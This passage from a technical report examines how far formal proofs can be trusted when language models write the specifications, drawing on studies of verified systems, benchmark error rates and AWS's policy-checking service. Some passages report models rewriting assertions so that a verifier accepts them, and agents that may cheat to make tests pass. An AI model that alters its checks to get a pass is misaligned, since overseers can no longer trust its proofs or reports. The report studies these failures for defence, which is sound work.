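These figures are judgments. Rushby based the ranking on personal experience, cited no frequencies, and left trying such figures on real systems to future work. His figure for formalization assumes that people have challenged the specification thoroughly by proving statements that should follow from it, looking for counterexamples to statements that should not, and running it as a program where the language allows. A formula that comes straight from a translator has had none of these checks.

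### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

The best available check on the ranking is *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. A distributed system runs on several servers that have to stay consistent when messages go missing or a server crashes. Two of the prototypes, IronFleet and Verdi, make a group of servers behave like a single one. The third, Chapar, stores data so that no user sees an effect before its cause.

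The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs. They read the code and specifications, and ran the servers while a tool duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and returned spurious errors. They also checked whether a bug in one system occurred in the others. They paid special attention to the protocols, the intricate rules servers use to reach agreement, but none of the 16 bugs they found were there.

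Eleven of the bugs were in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi treated each read from the network as a whole request, and crashed when a request arrived in pieces. It also erased its old snapshot of the data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash at the wrong moment lost data. In another case, a recursive function from the verified part ran out of stack memory when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because the proof did not cover memory use.

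Three bugs were in IronFleet's verification tools. Its build program stopped reading the verifier's output before the message that the prover had crashed, so after a crash it reported success for any program, even one that asserted "false". A packaging mistake in the same release made the prover crash. The verifier also reported that it had found no errors if a user interrupted it on Linux or macOS. A small, trustworthy proof checker would not have helped with any of these bugs, because they were in the software around it.

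The other two bugs were in specifications. A client that gets no reply sends its request again, so a server must recognize duplicates and carry out each request only once. IronFleet's server did this, but its specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because they had set out to prove "linearizability", which as they understood it did not include this requirement.

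Chapar's faulty specification was in an example program where one user uploads a photo and then a post announcing it. An assertion should have checked that anyone who saw the post could also see the photo. Instead it checked again that the post was visible, which the surrounding condition had already established, so the assertion was always true.

Both specifications were too weak, but neither made a server misbehave. Fonseca and colleagues explain that a verified component can fail only if its code contains a mistake and the specification or the tools contain a second mistake that hides the first. IronFleet's programmers knew that servers need to recognize duplicates, so they wrote code for it even though the specification didn't require it. If one language model writes both the code and the formal specification, a single misreading could produce both mistakes.

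| Trusted part | Rushby's suggested doubt | Bugs found | Systems affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | about 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 2 of 3 |
| Code and resources outside the proof | about 1 in 10,000 | 11 | 2 of 3 |
| Proof tools | 1 in 100,000 or less | 3 | 1 of 3 |

The last column roughly matches Rushby's order. It is the relevant column because a doubt in the ledger is the chance that a part contains any fault at all. Ranking by number of bugs gives a different order, with incomplete analysis far ahead and specifications last. The column doesn't show where the prover belongs, because the study did not include a search for bugs in the core of the verifiers. The proportions are also thousands of times higher than Rushby's figures, but he had in mind small safety monitors under intense scrutiny, and the systems studied were prototypes.

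### Why bug counts are not rates

Two in three is not a usable failure rate for the specification line. Calculating a rate of specification bugs would require the number of specified properties that could have been wrong, which the study does not report, although it gives the systems' total size as about 108,000 lines. No one knows how many verified systems exist, or how many have undergone an eight-month search. The three systems were also prominent examples, not a random sample. Even in a random sample, two out of three would be compatible with any true proportion from about 9% to 99%.

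The numerator, the count of bugs, is also uncertain because it depends on how hard people looked and where. Fonseca and colleagues mention an earlier study that tested 11 compilers and found more than 325 bugs, of which 11 were in CompCert, a verified compiler. That share is small, but it isn't the chance that a verified compiler will mistranslate a given program. Bugs also differ widely in how often they cause trouble. A bug triggered by a request arriving in pieces could appear on any busy network, while one that requires a server to fall half a million requests behind would affect few servers.

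Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555, but declined to compare the totals because those systems are larger and have many more users. Still, finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems after a long search is good evidence that the proofs worked for the part they covered.

The record is more useful for deciding what to test. The researchers' test suite could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. For specifications they used "negative testing", in which a tool deliberately damages the program and runs the verifier again. If the program still passes, the specification doesn't require the behavior that was removed. The tool needed between 18 and 8,015 attempts on average to rediscover the missing rule about duplicates, depending on which IronFleet function it was applied to. The method needs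 no reference formula, so it would suit machine-written specifications. For the robot, the tool might delay the brakes by ten steps. If the controller still passed, the engineer would know that the formula had lost its deadline.

### How verified systems declare what they trust

Some projects publish lists of their own assumptions, though without figures. The seL4 developers list seven assumptions about code and hardware and two about logic and the prover. They assume that the boot code is correct; people have reviewed it by hand, and the developers once proved an earlier version correct. For virtual memory, the developers proved a set of conditions under which the kernel's memory behaves as the proof assumes, but readers have to trust that the set is complete. Devices that write directly to memory could overwrite the kernel, so users must verify the drivers or do without such devices.

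The proof that secrets do not leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape. The developers say this assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing. Counting it as a 100% doubt would make the total useless, so the sensible response is to narrow the claim, as the developers do, to leaks through the channels in the model. Assumptions can also be removed. On some processors, users no longer need to trust the compiler, because an automatic tool proves that the compiled program matches the C code.

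Verification work with language models needs longer lists of trusted parts. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) attaches specifications and proofs to 500 real issues, mostly bug reports, from open-source Python projects. Proving a whole project correct would be impractical, so each proof covers a model of the changed code and relies on axioms, which are unproved statements about what the existing functions do. The paper's central claim is that if the modeled code satisfies the specification, the equivalent Python patch will pass the project's hidden tests.

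The researchers audited two "trust points" but did not prove them. One is that the axioms are true of the real functions, and the other is that the Python patch does the same as the verified code. They tested the axioms by running the real functions on random and hand-picked inputs, and rejected an axiom after a single violation. They tested the code by comparing their model with the real function on at least 100,000 generated inputs. With two of their three verification tools, they had to compare a Python translation written by a language model, and they call this translation the weakest link in the guarantee.

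The researchers state elsewhere in the paper that nothing can guarantee that a specification matches informal intent, yet the specification is not one of the two trust points. Their measurements suggest that it deserves the most doubt. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 only the issue and the project's code and asked for a specification. Panels of language-model auditors passed an average of 56% of the results across the three tools. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was leaving out part of the behavior that the issue called for, so that a program could satisfy the specification without fixing the problem. In about 13%, the specification ruled out correct behavior.

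A doubt of nearly one in two is far higher than Rushby's one in 10,000. But the task was demanding, since a specification had to cover a fix that often spanned several functions, and the auditors' verdicts are uncertain. Many of the flaws also did no visible damage. When the model wrote a specification and then a patch, and the patch passed the hidden tests, the specification still failed the audit 50.5% of the time. But passing those tests is a fairly weak standard. In a baseline run, 85.0% of patches passed them, but only 58.2% survived when auditors also searched for inputs on which the patch and the correct fix behaved differently.

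Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, separate what they prove from what they trust more explicitly. Their software looks for coding tasks whose description contradicts the tests, because an agent given such a task may cheat to make the tests pass. One language-model agent turns the description into a formal specification without seeing the tests, and another formalizes the tests. The kernel, or core, of the Lean proof assistant then checks a proof that no program can satisfy both. Biyani and Dvijotham say this proof does not establish that the two formal texts are faithful to the description and the tests.

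In a manual audit, 52 of 60 certificates were faithful. The other eight (13%) had passed the same kernel check. Because the sample is small, the true share of unfaithful certificates could plausibly be between 6% and 25%. Biyani and Dvijotham therefore rank a certificate higher if a person has also compared the formal texts with the originals.

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) proposes a scale that grades a verification method from L0 to L5 by where the condition it checks comes from and what a pass guarantees. At L0, a language model supplied the condition. At L2, the condition comes from something independent, such as a known correct answer or a measurement. A second language model does not count as independent, since it may make the same mistakes as the first. L3 and L4 are for formal systems that can settle a property completely. L5 is for a method that could do so for every property,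 which is impossible.

Yin grades each component and each claim separately. The proof about the robot would rate L3 or L4 for the claim that the controller satisfies its formula, but only L0 for the claim that the formula means the same as the sentence. The level is a useful label for the ledger's evidence column, but it can't be used as the amount of doubt, because Yin states that a level is not a probability of being right. No independent human raters have tried the scale. When language models applied it, their ratings agreed fairly well with one another but only moderately with Yin's.

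### What failure-free operation can show

An engineer could also run the robot and count failures. Let p be the chance of failure on one demand. If demands are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

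p ≈ 3/n

The robot has to meet about 30,000 obstacles without a failure to support a failure rate of 10^-4. Bishop and colleagues' bound reached a similar level after only 50 obstacles, but it started from an expert's 99% confidence in the proof, while the 30,000 figure assumes no prior confidence.

Like Bishop and colleagues' bound, this limit requires obstacles representative of real use. The obstacles should also be independent, although Salako and Zhao (2022) derive cautious limits for assessors who doubt their independence in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. Someone must again judge the results against the English requirement, not the formula. If that person notices only half of the failures, the engineer needs 60,000 obstacles for the same limit.

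A longer run with no reported failures can even reduce confidence if the judge is unreliable. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) reports that Littlewood and David Wright found this when they combined test results from a fallible judge with a proof against a possibly wrong specification. For example, suppose an engineer is 99% sure that the judge works and the robot fails at one obstacle in 10,000, and assigns the remaining 1% to the possibility that the judge misses every failure and the robot often stops late. The robot then passes 30,000 obstacles with no reported failure. A working judge would be expected to report about three failures and had only a 5% chance of reporting none, while a judge that misses every failure was certain to report none. By Bayes' rule, the engineer's confidence that the robot is acceptable falls from 99% to 83%.

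Under the 3/n rule, supporting Rushby's figure of 10^-4 for wrong formalization with measurements would require about 30,000 comparable specifications, all independently checked and none of them wrong. His 10^-5 for the proof tools would require 300,000 checked verifications. The same rule limits how low a failure rate can be claimed for any translator whose guarantee rests on a sample of checked translations.

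The aviation target is one failure in a billion hours. Rushby quotes a figure of 114,000 years of testing from a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli, which is a billion hours. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the target would take three times as long. Large fleets accumulate hours faster, but not fast enough. *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) reports that the Airbus A320 family had made some 80 million flights by 2013, averaging a little under two hours each, and that Airbus flight-control systems have apparently had no critical failure. Treating those flights as 160 million failure-free hours on one unchanging system gives a 95% limit of about two failures in 100 million hours, which is still nearly 20 times the target. Collecting even that much evidence took decades of passenger flights.

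### Confidence in perfection

Engineers can claim that a system is perfect instead of claiming that it has a tiny failure rate. To be 99% confident that a system will handle 100 demands without failing, they need a failure rate of about 10^-4 per demand. For 10,000 demands, they need about 10^-6. If they are 99% confident that the system is perfect, they can be 99% confident that it will handle any number of demands. Zhao and colleagues asked how much a record of failure-free operation can raise confidence that a system is perfect.

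Suppose that before the robot starts work, the engineer holds these beliefs:

- 95% that it will never miss its deadline;
- 4% that it fails at some rate above zero but below one in 1,000;
- 1% that it fails at a rate of one in 1,000 or more.

Zhao and colleagues require no more detail than this, because assessors can rarely describe their beliefs about every possible rate. Like Bishop and colleagues, they then take the worst case that fits the expert's statements, here the one that leaves the least confidence in perfection after n successes. In that worst case, the 4% belongs to a failure rate so close to zero that no test would reveal it, and the 1% belongs to a rate of exactly one in 1,000. Bayes' rule then gives the confidence in perfection as

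0.95 / (0.95 + 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.999^n)

After 3,000 successes this probability is 95.9%. It can never exceed 0.95/0.99, or about 96.0%, however long the robot runs, because a clean record removes the doubt about frequent failures but not about rare ones. If the engineer had put 1% on the low failure rates and 4% on the high ones, the limit would be 99.0%.

Whether trials reveal a mistranslation depends on the kind of error. A lost deadline would soon be noticed because the controller would always brake late, but a mishandled "unless" may matter so rarely that it goes unnoticed in every trial.

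Zhao and colleagues consider the worst case too pessimistic to be much use in practice. They suggest that, before seeing any test results, assessors rule out detailed beliefs that no reasonable person would hold, such as one that puts the whole 4% right next to zero. This gives better results, but they do not claim that the figures in their examples are realistic.

In either version, most of the final confidence comes from the 95% that the engineer started with. Zhao examined whether the record of similar systems from the same development process could supply that figure. He found that modest experience with many systems is worth more than massive experience with a few. His most useful results assumed 50 earlier systems, more than a company is likely to have, and he notes that random samples of programs hardly exist outside small experiments. Translators are unusual because a language model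 can translate thousands of requirements under the same conditions. Researchers can therefore measure its error rate if they can tell which translations are correct.

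## Benchmark experiments: how often translators are wrong

A benchmark for translators is a list of requirements, each with a reference formula. Researchers run a translator on every requirement, and a program checks whether each result is equivalent to its reference. The error rate is the share of results that are not equivalent.

This count includes harmless errors. The program would record an error if the translator turned the robot's requirement into the stricter "stopped at once", just as it would for "eventually stopped". An equivalence check therefore tends to give a higher error rate than the one the engineer needs. Researchers could count the harmful errors separately, because software that can decide equivalence can usually also decide whether one formula implies another.

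### One translator, before and after cleaning

*NEUROSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) tested a translator built from two language models. Each model writes two formulas for a sentence, one with low randomness and one with high. Software then looks for runs that some of the four formulas accept and others reject. One of the models judges whether the sentence allows each of these runs, and both models use the verdicts to revise their formulas. A mistake shared by all four formulas produces no disagreement, so this process doesn't catch it.

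The test data came from four public collections with 318 pairs of sentences and formulas. Saha and colleagues inspected the pairs first and removed 154 of them, or 48.43%.

| Reason for removal | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The same pair was in both the training data and the test data | 76 |
| The sentence had two readings of its timing | 60 |
| The reference was wrong, trivial, or changed meaning when runs are finite | 18 |

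About half of the removed pairs were therefore duplicates, all from one collection. A translator that learns from the training data could have copied their answers.

In a typical ambiguous sentence, a robot must go first to one place, then to another, and stay there. It is unclear whether "first" forbids the robot from passing through the second place before it reaches the first. The reference formulas consistently allow this. Saha and colleagues think the stricter reading is better, because a writer who includes "first" probably means something by it. They removed these pairs instead of choosing a reading, and reworded seven other sentences in which a word like "there" could refer to either place.

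Two of the collections contained such sentences, and Saha and colleagues published results with and without them. The counts below are calculated from their percentages. Both columns exclude the duplicates and the faulty references.

| Collection | Errors with ambiguous pairs | Errors without them |
|---|---|---|
| ConfoNL, instructions for robots | 12 of 98 (12.2%) | 3 of 84 (3.6%) |
| SynthNL, artificial sentences | 23 of 95 (24.2%) | 0 of 49 |
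| Both | 35 of 193 (18.1%) | 3 of 133 (2.3%) |

The cleaning reduced the error rate by a factor of eight and mattered more than the elaborate method. With a simpler method, in which Saha and colleagues gave the same models a few examples and asked for a formula, the cleaning raised accuracy on SynthNL from 76.5% to 97.4%.

The 18.1% error rate counts a translation as wrong whenever it follows a reasonable reading that the benchmark's creators did not choose, and the 2.3% rate covers only unambiguous sentences, so neither is the engineer's chance of error. The 2.3% rate is also imprecise, because three errors in 133 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 6%. An engineer can't delete an ambiguous requirement, because the robot will behave in one way or the other. On the ambiguous pairs, the translator agreed with the reference only about half the time. If a third of a project's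 requirements were ambiguous, and the translator picked the unintended reading for half of them, ambiguity alone would make about 17% of the translations wrong.

### When the reference is wrong

Some benchmarks give conflicting reference formulas for the same instruction. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports 114 such instructions in one widely used collection. A translator that always gives the same formula for the same text will be marked wrong at least once for each of them.

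Other references are merely doubtful. One instruction in the collection has the form "if A, then B", followed by "this scenario has to always hold for the first 3 to 12 time units". A language model applied the interval to the whole rule, so that A implies B between 3 and 12 units from the start. The reference applies the interval to B alone, so that whenever A occurs, B must hold from 3 to 12 units afterwards. Wang, Luo and colleagues count the model's formula as an error, but the phrase "the first 3 to 12 time units" supports that formula at least as well as the reference.

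Reference specifications for whole programs can be worse. Amster and colleagues cite a benchmark for generating verified programs. Its creators reviewed the specifications by hand and found that about a tenth were too weak and another sixth were poorly translated from the task.

Errors in the references matter most when the translator is good. Suppose a translator is wrong on 1% of requirements and, independently, 5% of the references are wrong. Out of 1,000 requirements, the translator gets 10 wrong, and the check flags nearly all of those. It also flags about 50 correct translations whose references are wrong. The measured error rate is therefore about 6%, six times the true rate.

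Let e be the true error rate, r the share of wrong references and m the measured rate. If two wrong formulas never happen to agree, then

m = e + r − er, and so e = (m − r) / (1 − r)

An engineer who measured a 6% error rate and knew that exactly 5% of the references were wrong could recover the true rate of 1%. But if the share of wrong references might be anywhere from 3% to 7%, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 3%. A larger benchmark would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the references.

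Wrong references can also hide errors. If whoever wrote the reference misread the sentence the same way the translator did, the two formulas agree and the translation counts as correct. Researchers can remove most false alarms by inspecting only the disagreements, about 60 of the 1,000 cases here, but this will not uncover shared misreadings.

### When the translator also sees faulty code

A proof about a program often needs details such as variable names and loop conditions, so people may show the translator the code along with the requirement. The translator may then describe what the code does instead of what it is required to do. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested this with 1,403 C programs that people had written for programming contests, of which 500 solved their problem and 903 gave wrong answers.

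Each of three language models received a contest problem and a program, with no hint about whether the program was right, and wrote a specification. A verifier then tried to prove that the program satisfied it. When the program is wrong, a faithful specification makes the proof fail, so a successful proof is a false guarantee.

| Result for the 903 faulty programs | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
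|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful specification, proof fails | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Unfaithful specification, proof fails | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Specification follows the faulty code, proof succeeds | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Specification too weak, proof succeeds | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Unclear | 82 | 303 | 116 |
| Invalid syntax | 413 | 176 | 390 |

Each model wrote a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. Most of the other specifications did no harm because they didn't lead to a proof. But 83 faulty programs passed verification with GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, 69 with DeepSeek's and 33 with GPT-5.5's. For all three models, more of these specifications described what the faulty code did than were merely too weak. Those that described the faulty code contained the same mistake as the code, a problem that IronFleet's users did not have.

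How much a proof should raise confidence in a program depends on how much more often the verifier proves correct programs than faulty ones. With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, it proved 14.6% of the correct programs and 9.2% of the faulty ones, so by Bayes' rule a proof multiplies the odds that a program is correct by only 1.6. With GPT-5.5's specifications, it proved 25.2% of the correct programs and 3.7% of the faulty ones, so a proof multiplies the odds by about seven. If one program in ten is faulty, a proof lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to 6.5% with GPT-5.4-mini's specifications and to 1.6% with GPT-5.5's.

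Wang, Chen and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning, which probably made the results worse. In *LiveFMBench*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on a related task, adding the specifications a verifier needs to prove a stated property of a C program. All five did better with extended reasoning than without it.

Xu and colleagues also found that models sometimes got a proof by altering the code or assertions they were supposed to verify. In one case, a program contained the assertion that every element of an array was zero. The model rewrote the assertion to allow some ones as well, and the verifier accepted the result. When the researchers stopped counting these proofs, measured success fell by about 20% on average.

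Counting proofs is a poor way to score a translator, even on correct, unaltered programs. On these, Wang, Chen and colleagues got more proofs when they withheld the requirement (22.7%) than when they supplied it (18.5%). One problem defines a growing diamond of cells step by step, and the program computes the number of cells with a closed formula. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it repeated the closed formula, and the verifier proved it at once. When it was also given the requirement, it wrote the step-by-step definition, which may be more faithful, but the verifier failed to prove that the formula matches it.

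The labels in the table are uncertain. The researchers ran each program on up to 40 contest tests while software checked the specification, which should reject wrong answers and accept right ones. They then compared these automatic labels with human analysis of 50 specifications per model. Agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.51 and 0.57 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa rose to between 0.67 and 0.72 when they left out the unclear cases.

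People judged 15 of the 50 specifications from GPT-5.5 faithful, while the software judged only 7 faithful. The software put 13 in the unclear group, often because GPT-5.5 writes complicated specifications that the tests cannot run. If all 303 of GPT-5.5's unclear specifications were faithful, its share of faithful ones would be 60% instead of 26%. The rate of false guarantees is more reliable, since it depends only on whether the program was faulty and the verifier accepted it.

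### Checks that need no reference

A new project has no reference formulas to check a translation against, so some researchers look for errors by translating the formula back into English.

Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, uses two language models. One describes in English what a formal specification guarantees, without seeing the requirement. The other compares this description with the requirement to check whether they mean the same thing. In one example, the requirement is to remove the first element from an array. The first model describes the specification as keeping everything except the last element, and the second detects that the element is removed from the wrong end.

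To test the tool, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications in four formal languages. They created most of the faulty pairs by damaging correct ones, for example by negating a statement or changing a number. Of the 1,854 faithful pairs, 1,029 contain harmless rewrites, so that a model can't score well just by detecting edits. Every faulty specification in Dafny, a language used for verifying programs, still passes verification.

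| Language | Faulty pairs caught | False alarms on faithful pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 94.5% | 8.3% |
| Lean | 88.4% | 12.6% |
| Rocq | 98.2% | 22.2% |

These figures measure how well a checker works, not how often a translator is wrong. The share of faulty pairs in the collection, about 43%, doesn't give a translator's error rate either, because the researchers chose it. An engineer can still combine the checker's figures with an error rate from another source. Suppose a translator gets 50 of 1,000 specifications wrong. With the Dafny figures, the checker would catch about 47 of those and also flag about 79 correct ones. About three of the 874 that pass would be wrong, so the chance that a specification is wrong would fall from 5% before the check to about 0.3% for one that passes.

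That calculation assumes that a translator's own mistakes are as easy to spot as the planted ones, which is doubtful. In the Isabelle and Rocq languages, more than 80% of the faulty pairs contain a negated statement, which Amster and colleagues call the easiest defect in the benchmark to catch. They also cite an earlier comparison that used mathematical statements written by a model and labeled by people. In that comparison, back-translation did worse than showing one model both texts, scoring 0.65 against 0.85 on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. The comparison used an older model throughout, so the question is still open.

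Hiding the requirement from the first model seems to help. When Amster and colleagues gave it the requirement, the tool caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the faulty pairs. A model given the requirement is apparently more likely to report what the specification is supposed to mean.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, also translate the English description into a second formula and use a solver to check whether the two formulas are equivalent. They tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Rules that still failed the check after attempts at repair were 1.4 to 2.5 times as likely to show a change of meaning when a separate language model compared the original rule with its back-translation.

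Amrollahi and colleagues warn that two equivalent formulas can both be wrong, as the robot example shows. The formula "whenever there is an obstacle, eventually stopped" is translated into English as "whenever there is an obstacle, the robot eventually stops", which is then translated back into the same formula. The two formulas match, but both lack the deadline, which was lost in the first step. A comparison with the original sentence, as in claimcheck, might catch the loss.

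Saha and colleagues used a different check on 108 sections of Virginia's driving code. For each formula, software produced a short run that breaks it, and people judged whether that run also breaks the law. It did for 89 of the 106 formulas reviewed (84%). This check can reveal only formulas that forbid something legal. If a formula is too weak, every run that breaks it also breaks the law, so the formula passes. The 84% therefore gives no upper bound on the rate of harmful errors.

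Saha and colleagues print one of these formulas as an example of the method's strengths, but it contains the robot's mistake. Drivers must pull over for an emergency vehicle "as quickly as traffic and highway conditions permit". The formula only requires them to pull over eventually, so a driver who does so long after the ambulance has gone would satisfy it.

### From a benchmark to a new project

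An engineer who applies a published error rate to a project assumes that the project's requirements resemble the benchmark's. Statisticians call the group from which a frequency comes its reference class. A single requirement belongs to many reference classes, which can have very different error rates. The robot's requirement, for example, belongs to the classes of robot instructions, sentences with a deadline, sentences by a particular author, and inputs to a particular model version.

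Measured failure rates can vary greatly with the problems chosen. With GPT-5.4-mini's specifications, 40% of the faulty contest programs without branches or loops got a false proof, but only about 1% of those with nested loops did, because the verifier could prove almost nothing about such programs. Wang, Luo and colleagues found that one model's error rate ranged from 42% to 65% across groups of requirements in two temporal logics, and that in one of the logics the model made errors most often on the simplest group.

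Benchmarks also tend to be easier than real documents. Saha and colleagues' four formulas were equivalent for 86.7% of the ConfoNL sentences, which average 9 words, but for only 25.0% of the sections of Virginia's driving code, which average 273 words. Two formulas that differ in meaning can't both be right translations of the same text, so the error rate must be far higher on the driving code than on the benchmark. Most of the pairs in the claimcheck collection come from mathematics competitions, which are even further from an engineer's work. A vendor may also replace the model after the study, in which case the published rate describes only the old model.

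Ambiguity is a different problem, because choosing a better benchmark would not solve it. Only the writer of an ambiguous sentence can say which meaning they intended, so counting such cases as errors blames the translator for the writer's omission.

A translator can score higher on a public benchmark than it would on a new project's requirements, because the model may have seen the benchmark and its answers during training. Xu and colleagues compared 270 C programs from before 2025 with 360 from a 2025 competition. For models using extended reasoning, the average success rate on a single attempt was 30.8% on the older programs and 10.2% on the newer ones. Some of that drop may be because the models were less familiar with the newer programs, but those programs are also longer and more complex. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare old and new programs of equal difficulty.

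Engineers can address these objections by making their own benchmark. They can draw a random sample of the project's requirements, run the exact translator they intend to use, and have experts compare the results with the original sentences. The sample comes from the right reference class, at least until the model or the style of the requirements changes. The experts can ask whoever wrote an ambiguous sentence what it means and have it reworded. If the requirements are unpublished, the model is unlikely to have seen the answers. The experts can also record which errors are harmful, which a plain equivalence check does not show.

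The sample's size then becomes the main limit. By the 3/n rule, supporting a harmful error rate below 1% takes about 300 translations without a harmful error, and many projects have fewer requirements than that. If a project has 100 requirements and the experts check 30 at random without finding an error, about eight of the other 70 could still be wrong. The experts could check all 100, but then the engineer would be relying on their reading of the formulas and would no longer need the translator's error rate. A team can get a larger sample by pooling translations from several projects, provided that the projects are similar and the translator uses the same model for all of them.

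## A commercial service: why 99% soundness is not 99% confidence in a verdict

A vendor that runs one translator for many customers can test it on more cases than most single projects could. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells such a translator as part of Automated Reasoning checks, a service that compares a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. An airline could use it to stop a chatbot from promising refunds that the airline's rules don't allow. AWS's launch notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS still used the 99% figure in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (June 2026).

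In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, the service's developers (An, Bayless and colleagues) tested the whole process by comparing final verdicts with labels, rather than formulas with reference formulas. A translation error therefore counts only if it changes a verdict, which is closer to what an engineer wants to know about the end-to-end claim.

### From a policy to a verdict

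An and colleagues explain the service with the example of an invented park. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off, and any discount carries a $10 fee. Visitors can pay up to half the admission with credits, but anyone who uses them gets at most 25% off. Each credit is worth $1 and costs $0.60, and credits come in packs of five. A 10% tax applies to the final expense. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for admission in the low season, and the chatbot answers that it isn't.

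The service reaches a verdict in four steps:

1. Formalize the policy. A language model translates the document piece by piece into rules such as "if it is low season, the admission fee is 0.75 times the base fee". Software then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. The resulting set of rules is called the policy model.
2. Vet the policy model. In this optional step, people read the rules, either in logic or in template English, and try them on test cases. Software also looks for contradictions and unused variables.
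3. Translate the answer. Three language models separately turn the question and answer into premises (a senior, low season, $35.40) and a conclusion (no entry). A solver compares the translations and gives each pair of premises and conclusion a confidence score, which is the share of translations that support it. By default all three must.
4. Check the conclusion. The solver works out whether the conclusion must be true if the policy model and the premises are. If so, the verdict is "Valid". Other verdicts cover answers that contradict the rules, answers that depend on unstated facts, and texts that the models translated differently or not at all.

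In the park example, the verdict is that the answer depends on unstated facts, because the senior would pay $35.75 without credits but $35.34 with 15 credits. When An and colleagues asked two Claude models to judge the answer directly, both called it valid and dismissed the credits without working out the price.

Every "Valid" verdict depends on two translations, one of the policy and one of the answer. AWS's documentation for the service, *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, warns that translation may contain errors, and it claims mathematical soundness only for the solver's step.

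### Where a wrong approval comes from

Suppose the service approves an answer that the test labels as not valid. If the solver is sound, the translated conclusion follows from the policy model and the translated premises. So either the policy model differs from the policy, the translated premises or conclusion differ from the text, or the label is wrong.

Unlike the robot's formula, a policy model is dangerous if it is too strong, because the solver takes it as an assumption. In an example from AWS, full-time employees with more than 12 months' service can take parental leave. If the translator dropped "full-time", the rule would also cover part-time employees, and the service would approve an answer that wrongly promised them leave.

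The service can also miss part of the text it is checking. AWS's example is "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy model has no variable for whether a note is fake, the service may return "Valid", although it will probably list the fake note as untranslated.

An and colleagues report ten wrong approvals at the default setting but don't break them down by cause. They do describe a way to isolate faults in the policy model. The solver can generate scenarios from the rules alone, without translating any answer. In one AWS example, an employee is eligible for leave after three months. If an expert knows this should be impossible, the rules must be at fault. A wrong verdict on a handwritten question and answer could come from the translation of the policy into rules or from the translation of the question and answer.

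Some of the ten may be labeling errors. An and colleagues started with 391 questions and answers about 59 documents, and made 172 of their 186 "not valid" cases by altering correct answers. For example, they removed a condition from an answer to make it incomplete. If the question already states that condition, the shortened answer is still correct, but approving it would count as a mistake. The altered data are not public, so outsiders can't check for such errors.

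In a small case study of Ryanair's refund policy, the service approved 13 of 62 answers when it used an unvetted policy model, two of them wrongly. After people spent several hours revising the model, the service approved 20, all correctly. This suggests that the policy model caused the two wrong approvals, but the evidence is weak. Only about a third of the test answers were held out from the vetting, and 20 approvals without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%. Vetting can also change the descriptions of variables, which the language models use to translate answers, so better translation may explain some of the improvement.

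The people doing the vetting also found questions that no translator could settle. The policy says passengers "may be entitled" to a refund if their flight is at least five hours late, but does not say whether this includes passengers who flew anyway.

### Two error rates from the same ten mistakes

An and colleagues used unvetted policy models for the main test. They checked each of 563 answers three times, which gave 1,689 verdicts, and treated every verdict except "Valid" as a rejection.

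| | Approved | Rejected | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer valid | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
| Answer not valid | 10 | 548 | 558 |
| All | 179 | 1,510 | 1,689 |

They define soundness as one minus the share of all verdicts that are wrong approvals:

1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%

The missing 0.6% is a joint error rate, the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong. Someone looking at an approved answer needs a different figure, the error rate among accepted, which is 10/179, or 5.6%. It is more than nine times as high because the service approved only about one answer in nine. In general,

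joint error rate = share accepted × error rate among accepted

and here 0.6% = 10.6% × 5.6%.

A service can therefore improve its soundness just by approving fewer answers. One that never approved anything would score 100%. One that approved a random 1.5% of answers without reading them would score 99.5% on this test, slightly better than Amazon's service, although a third of its approvals would be wrong. An and colleagues acknowledge that soundness "rewards abstention", so they also report recall, the share of valid answers that a service approves, which would be zero for a service that never approved anything. Amazon's service had a recall of 14.9%.

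The advertised "99% accuracy" is hard to reconcile with these results unless it means soundness. Accuracy normally means the share of verdicts that match the labels, which was about 42%. If "detecting correct responses" means approving them, the relevant figure is recall, which was 14.9%.

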